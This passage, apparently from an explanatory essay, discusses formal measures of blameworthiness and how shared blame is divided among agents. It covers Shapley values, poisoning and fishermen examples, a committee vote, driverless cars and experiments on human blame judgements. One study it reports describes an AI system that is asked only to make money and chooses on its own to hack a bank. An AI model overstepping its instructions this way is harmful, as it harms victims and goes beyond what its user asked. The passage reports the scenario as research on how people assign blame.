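The first clause is interventional, like δ, but the second needs the probability that an action would be an actual cause, which is counterfactual.

When there are only two actions, the second clause makes a difference only if some causes are not but-for causes, as happens when there are backups. If every cause were a but-for cause and the outcome were equally likely under both actions, the cases where only the first action produces it would be exactly as common as the cases where only the second does. The agent would then have the same chance of causing the outcome either way, so the clause would be redundant.

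To see how this brings back counterfactuals, suppose an agent adds poison A to a drink that already contains poison B. Each poison kills half of the people who take it alone, and the two together also kill half. Nobody dies without poison. Here are two models that fit these facts:

| Model | Share of people | Poison A only | Poison B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same victims | 1/2 | dies | dies | dies |
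| Same victims | 1/2 | lives | lives | lives |
| Different victims | 1/2 | lives | dies | dies |
| Different victims | 1/2 | dies | lives | lives |

In the first model, some people are vulnerable to both poisons. In the second, B neutralises A, so anyone who takes both is affected only by B. As with the two buttons, trials can't distinguish these models.

Adding poison A leaves the probability of death at 1/2, so δ is 0 in both models. If the victims are the same, either poison alone would have killed anyone who dies, so the agent's poison is a cause of the death. The agent had a 1/2 chance of causing a death by adding it and no chance otherwise, so the second clause applies and the degree of responsibility for a death is α/2. If the victims are different, the agent's poison never causes a death in this drink, and the degree is 0.

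An autopsy that showed which poison had acted could settle the question, but only by adding a variable to the model. In the firing squad example, we may already have such a variable. If we can see whose bullets hit the victim, we can use ordinary trials to estimate each soldier's chance of causing the death.

### What people judge

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested whether people judge wrongness and blame in the same way. In one setting, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she believed this would burn her partner, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Each of the eight settings had eight versions, one for each combination of these factors. In the first experiment, 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

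| Factor | Share of variation in wrongness | Share of variation in blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed | 62% | 50% |
| What the agent wanted | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm happened | 3% | 22% |

The three factors roughly correspond to δ (computed from the agent's own beliefs), intention and causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study as evidence that people distinguish forward-looking judgements from backward-looking ones. The study also suggests that their "degree of blameworthiness", which ignores what actually happened, is closer to what people call wrongness than to what they call blame.

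The factors' effects on blame were mostly additive. Interactions between desire and the other two factors each explained less than 0.1% of the variation in blame. This is evidence against multiplying the three parts, because people gave some blame for harm the agent neither expected nor wanted. But the percentages can't serve as weights in a formula, since they depend on how strongly the scenarios varied each factor. The agents either believed harm would happen or did not, so we can learn little from the experiment about intermediate values of δ.

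Adding the three parts together doesn't work either. In a later experiment, Cushman found that participants assigned less blame and punishment to an agent who tried and failed to cause harm if the same harm then happened by other means than if it never happened. The agent didn't cause the harm in either case and had the same beliefs and desires in both, so any formula that uses only the three parts would give the same result. To explain the difference, Cushman proposes that people use two processes. In one, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the action and consider the agent's state of mind.

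In practice, people may not keep the two kinds of information separate. Kupfer et al. (2026) note in *Mental states* that outcomes can also affect what people infer about an agent's state of mind. Someone who hears that Jenny's partner was burned may be more inclined to think Jenny expected it. Cushman's participants had less room to make this inference because the scenarios stated what she believed.

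In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about a user and an AI system involved in hacking a bank. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts. In another, the user asked it only to make money quickly, and the AI itself chose to break in. In total, 110 people each read one of these versions and gave ratings from 0 to 100. For the counterfactual question, they rated how likely the losses would have been without the user's contribution and without the AI's.

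| Rating | AI, told to hack | AI, chose to hack | User, ordered the hack | User, asked only for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 47 | 74 | 87 | 50 |
| Foreseeability | 52 | 69 | 82 | 42 |
| Likelihood of the losses without this agent | 21 | 19 | 23 | 41 |

Blame for the AI rose by 27 points while its counterfactual rating hardly changed. People thought the losses depended less on the user and blamed the user less, as δ would predict. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the bank. Blame for giving the order fell from 87 to 57 and blame for carrying it out rose from 47 to 87, with no significant change in either counterfactual rating.

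So people's blame doesn't depend only on how much they think an agent's contribution mattered. This fits the decision to treat intention separately, but it doesn't refute the formula for blameworthiness. If we calculate δ from the agent's own beliefs, the foreseeability ratings, which did change, may be a better guide to it. The alternatives also differed between the versions. An AI that chose to hack could have made money legally, whereas one that was ordered to hack could only have refused, and some participants may have thought it couldn't refuse. The counterfactual question was about the agent's absence, not these alternatives. Carro and Lagnado also didn't correct these comparisons for the number of tests they ran, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two ratings were equal.

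Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how 199 American mock jurors divided fault for accidental harms involving generative AI, such as the deletion of a shop's records. Each juror considered two of four scenarios and answered yes-or-no questions about the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. The questions were whether each party had caused the harm, had intended it, should have prevented it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Jurors then divided 100% of the fault among the three.

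Nguyen and colleagues predicted that parties who didn't cause the harm would get little or no fault. They also predicted that, among those who caused it by accident, fault would rise with the number of "yes" answers to the last two questions. When two such parties differed in this number, the one with more "yes" answers got at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, versus 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 percentage points in only 37% of pairs, versus 27% after shuffling.

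The answers therefore predict who gets more fault much better than they predict how much. A graded measure such as the degree of blameworthiness could explain part of the gap, since two people who both "could have prevented" a harm may have had very different chances of doing so. The study can't test this, because it combines avoidability and cost in a single question about "reasonable effort". It also provides little evidence about intention, since all the harms were accidental, or about whether people naturally require causation, since the jurors had learned beforehand that fault must pass a but-for test.

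The formulas don't represent who *should* have prevented the harm. In the deleted-records scenario, the shop's owner had promised to manage the server properly, while the user had made no such promise. If each could have reduced the risk by the same amount at the same cost, the formulas would assign them equal degrees of blameworthiness. The modeller could treat them differently only by excluding some precautions from the user's alternatives, as Braham and van Hees did when they left the Queen of England out of the story about the plant.

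## Blame shared among several agents

Friedenberg and Halpern use a version of the tragedy of the commons to show why the single-agent measure is not enough for groups. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish this year. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish anyway, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out.

One fisherman's restraint matters only if exactly 9 of the other 99 overfish. Even if he thought each of them had just a 20% chance of overfishing, the probability of exactly 9, and so his δ for the loss of the fish, would be about 0.002. With the gloomier beliefs in the example, it is practically 0. We can't say he should have believed otherwise, because his prediction was correct. Yet the fish would have survived if 91 of the fishermen had held back.

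Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed this problem. They found it disconcerting that each of n fishermen might get far less than 1/n of the blame when the collective, viewed as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1. They left open how to divide that blame, but thought Chockler and Halpern's older measures might help. If all 100 fishermen overfish, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, because 90 others would have to hold back before his choice became decisive. These degrees add up to about 1.1, and they don't account for how hard it would have been to persuade 90 people.

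Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, treat a group's blame as yes-or-no. A group is to blame for what happened if it had a strategy to prevent it. Any 91 of the fishermen are therefore to blame, but 90 are too few.

### The blame of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern instead define a degree of blameworthiness for groups. Let E₁ be the epistemic state that describes how things stood, and let E₂ be another epistemic state that the group G could have brought about by coordinating. The group's degree of blameworthiness for φ, relative to E₂, is

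gb(G, E₁, E₂, φ) = max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ)) × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)) / N.

This is the single-agent formula with epistemic states in place of actions. The cost c(G, E) includes the effort of coordinating to bring about E and the expected cost of what the members then do. The group's overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value the formula gives across all E₂ that the group could reach at finite cost.

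The definition compares epistemic states because a model of every way to coordinate would be enormous. For example, the fishermen might lobby for a legal limit on catches, install sensors that record how much each of them takes, or take a boat trip to build team spirit, which might make them more responsible but also pollute the lake. The definition requires only the cost of each scheme and the probabilities that would result from it.

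Suppose sensors would reduce each fisherman's chance of overfishing to 5%, independently of the others. The probability that at least 10 overfish would then be about 0.03, compared with almost 1 without sensors. If the sensors cost 20 and N = 100, the group's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.97 × 80/100 = 0.78. If no two fishermen speak the same language and coordination would cost 95, the degree is about 0.05.

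Unwillingness doesn't reduce the group's blame in the same way. If the fishermen could have lobbied for a limit but preferred not to, lobbying still counts as an option they had. Friedenberg and Halpern also require that adding members never lowers a group's blame, since the original members could still do everything they could before.

Friedenberg and Halpern's definition applies even if the fishermen don't behave like a single agent, because it depends only on what the group could have done and at what cost. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as a collective agent when we can successfully predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Fishermen who destroy a stock they all want to keep would probably fail that test.

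### Dividing the blame

To divide a group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time in a random order. Each member's share is the average amount by which the group's blame rises when that member joins. For a member j of a group of n people, this is

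the sum, over all groups G without j, of |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! × [gb(G with j) − gb(G)],

where |G| is the number of people in G and gb(G) is its overall degree of blameworthiness.

Suppose any group of fishermen could agree to hold back at no cost, while everyone outside it was certain to overfish. Only the 91st person to join would then raise the group's blame, from 0 to 1. Each fisherman is equally likely to be the 91st, so each gets 0.01. Similarly, if the earlier firing squad of ten could have agreed to refuse at no cost, each soldier gets 0.1 instead of at most one in a billion.

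The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the members doesn't change anyone's share.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if a member adds at least as much to every possible group in one scenario as in another, that member's share is at least as large in the first scenario.

Efficiency is the most controversial axiom. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members. He compared such responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a definite amount. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would reject efficiency in such cases. The Shapley value would still give each ingredient a number, by averaging over the orders in which a cook could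 add them, but that doesn't show that the number measures anything real about the stew.

Efficiency also makes each agent's share of the blame smaller in larger groups. Suppose ten bystanders watch a child drown, any one of them could have saved the child at no cost, and each knew that the others would do nothing. The single-agent formula gives each bystander a degree of blameworthiness of 1. The group's degree is also 1, so each bystander's share is only 0.1. Nine other people's failure to help does not seem to excuse anyone that much.

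Under the legal rule of joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the defendants, however many there are. Friedenberg and Halpern think this rule reflects considerations other than blameworthiness, such as the risk that one defendant can't pay. A simpler answer to the bystander problem is to keep two degrees of blameworthiness for each agent, one as an individual and one as a member of the group. A bystander then has 1 and 0.1, while a fisherman has about 0 and 0.01. This would fit Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion that people judge an agent in both ways.

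Symmetry means that rank, office and promises affect blame only if the model or the costs reflect them, as in the single-agent formula. Strong monotonicity makes a member's share depend only on what that member could have added to each group, so malice still makes no difference.

The axioms also conflict with another attractive principle. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams whose results fall short of the best they could have achieved. They prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the following two requirements at once:

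- Members who could not have improved any group's result get no blame.
- Members never get more blame for switching to behaviour that leads to an equal or better result, given what the others do.

The Shapley value violates the last requirement. Suppose a project is certain to succeed if Ana and Ben both follow a plan, and certain to fail if only Ana follows it. If Ana instead works around Ben, the project has a 0.2 chance of success whatever he does. Ben ignores the plan. None of these actions has a cost.

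| What Ana does | Chance of failure | Reduction possible by Ana alone | By Ben alone | By both | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Works around Ben | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Working around Ben makes failure less likely, but it raises Ana's share of the blame for failure from 0.1 to 0.4. When she follows the plan, Ben could have fixed everything by himself, so he gets most of the blame. When she works around him, only a change by both of them would help, so they share the blame equally. Assigning blame this way discourages people from working around an unreliable partner.

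We could avoid it by blaming people only for what they could have improved alone, but that brings back the fishermen's problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this method on four simulated agents who all chose the wrong action. When a change by one agent would have been enough to prevent the loss, the method assigned each agent blame for all of it, so the total blame was four times the loss. When at least two agents had to change, it assigned no blame to anyone. With the Shapley value, the agents' blame always added up to the loss.

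### A committee vote

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate their definition with a committee of seven. A bill needs four votes to pass, but five members vote no and it fails. One of these five, whom we can call the first member, had the following beliefs beforehand:

- Each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes.
- Any group of n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100n, which would raise everyone else's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points.
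- She could change her own vote to yes, at an additional cost of 2,000.

Since she votes no, the bill passes only if at least four of the other six vote yes, which has a probability of 0.544. If all seven members apply pressure, each of the other six votes yes with probability 0.95, and the bill passes with probability 0.998 even if she votes no. The increase is 0.453 and the cost is 700.

Friedenberg and Halpern do not state N in this example, but N = 5,000 reproduces all twelve degrees they report. With this value, the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. If she also changed her vote, the bill's chance of passing would rise by only another 0.002 and the cost would rise by 2,000, so the group isn't to blame for failing to choose that option.

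Her share is the average of the seven amounts she would add to groups of 0 to 6 others, because in a random order she is equally likely to join at each of these points. The last column is for a member with the same beliefs, except that each person's pressure adds only 3 percentage points.

| Others already in the group | Group's blame before she joins | She adds | She adds if changing her vote costs 500 | She adds if pressure is weaker |
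|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| **Average (her share)** | | **0.073** | **0.120** | **0.079** |

If changing her vote costs 500 instead of 2,000, the whole group's blame stays at 0.390 because its best option doesn't involve her vote. But a small group can't apply much pressure, so its best option is for her to change her vote. The lower cost makes that option better, and her share of the blame rises to 0.120.

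Weaker pressure reduces the whole group's blame from 0.390 to 0.317, because the members could have done less to save the bill. But her share rises slightly, from 0.073 to 0.079. If the other six apply strong pressure, the bill already has a 0.984 chance of passing and she can add almost nothing, but their weak pressure gives it only a 0.875 chance, so her help matters more. If she acts alone, she adds nearly as much as before, because most of that effect comes from changing her vote.

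Weaker pressure doesn't necessarily raise everyone's share of the blame. Under the first member's beliefs, the other six divide the remaining blame equally, so each gets (0.390 − 0.073)/6, or about 0.053. With weaker pressure, each gets about 0.040.

These other six include the two people who voted yes, because the first member's beliefs before the vote don't distinguish them from the rest. If we judge one of the yes-voters by her own beliefs, which are otherwise the same as the first member's, the group's blame is 0.157 and her share is 0.022. Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to the group's blame only when we calculate them all from the same beliefs and costs. If we judge each member by her own, the seven shares need not add up to the blame of any group.

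The first member's share is also lower than her blame as an individual, whereas the group measure raises the fishermen's blame from almost nothing. If her own vote were all she could have changed, δ would be 0.276, the probability that exactly three of the others vote yes. After the reduction for cost, her degree of blameworthiness would be 0.276 × 3,000/5,000 = 0.166.

### Two cars at a snowy junction

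*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value, but starts from what each group actually did. Two driverless cars approach a snowy junction from different directions, and neither brakes, so they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 had braked, with probability 0.6. The cars crash only if neither stops.

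For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep the strategies of the cars in the group fixed and let the others do whatever makes a crash least likely:

| Cars whose strategies stay fixed | What the other cars do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | | 1 |

If we add car 1 first, the probability of a crash rises by 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48. If we add it second, the probability rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average is 0.64, which is car 1's degree of responsibility. For car 2, the two increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its degree is 0.24. Car 1 is more responsible because it had better brakes for the conditions and so gave up a better chance of stopping. The two degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because even the best joint strategy leaves a 0.12 chance of a crash. If both cars brake and still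 crash, both degrees are 0.

Friedenberg and Halpern's method gives the same shares if nothing has a cost and each group can change only its own members' strategies. Car 1 alone could have reduced the probability of a crash by 0.8, car 2 alone by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. Car 1's share is the average of 0.8 and 0.88 − 0.4, which is 0.64 again. The two methods always agree under these conditions because the Shapley value is the same whether we calculate it from what the members contributed to the outcome or from what they could have done to prevent it.

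Friedenberg and Halpern's method and Mu and Najib's differ when acting otherwise is costly, since Mu and Najib's degree has no cost term. Suppose braking would have cost car 1 the equivalent of 2, perhaps because of a lorry close behind, and N = 10. Friedenberg and Halpern's method then reduces car 1's share to 0.47 and car 2's to 0.23, but Mu and Najib's degrees stay at 0.64 and 0.24. In Mu and Najib's framework, costs and rewards affect which strategies a car would choose, because each car weighs its reward against its degree of responsibility, but they don't affect how much responsibility it has for a given choice.

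### Which group measures need counterfactuals

Mu and Najib call their measure "counterfactual responsibility", but it is counterfactual only in the broad sense. Each number in the table is the probability of a crash under one combination of strategies. An experimenter could estimate all four probabilities by sending test cars through a snowy junction many times with each combination. Calculating the measure then requires only subtraction and averaging.

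Once we have the costs, Friedenberg and Halpern's group measure requires only interventional probabilities, like their single-agent version. It uses the probability of φ in each epistemic state separately, and the Shapley value only combines the resulting degrees of blame. For example, we could find out how much sensors would help the fishermen by installing them at a random half of many similar lakes.

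The Shapley value can also divide quantities that do need counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis. In one run the treatment fails, and they estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 54.4% of this effect to changes in the patient's condition and the rest to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and they use the Shapley value to divide that remainder between the two. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have been expected to predict the AI's responses should get only 73.5% of the blame.

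These figures concern what would have happened in that particular run, so data on treatments and results can't determine them. To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", which roughly means that outcomes move in only one direction as the hidden background factors increase. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) calculate how much each of an AI agent's actions contributed to its reward in a given run. They instead assume that the outcomes of different actions are independent, as Beckers's rule for pure chance does. Both groups point out that their assumption doesn't restrict which environments they can represent. This means data from an environment can't show which assumption is right.

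The choice of assumption can change who gets the blame. On the two-button machine, for example, noise monotonicity leads to model 1, where pressing the other button would not have saved the victim, while under independence it would have had a 1/2 chance of saving him.
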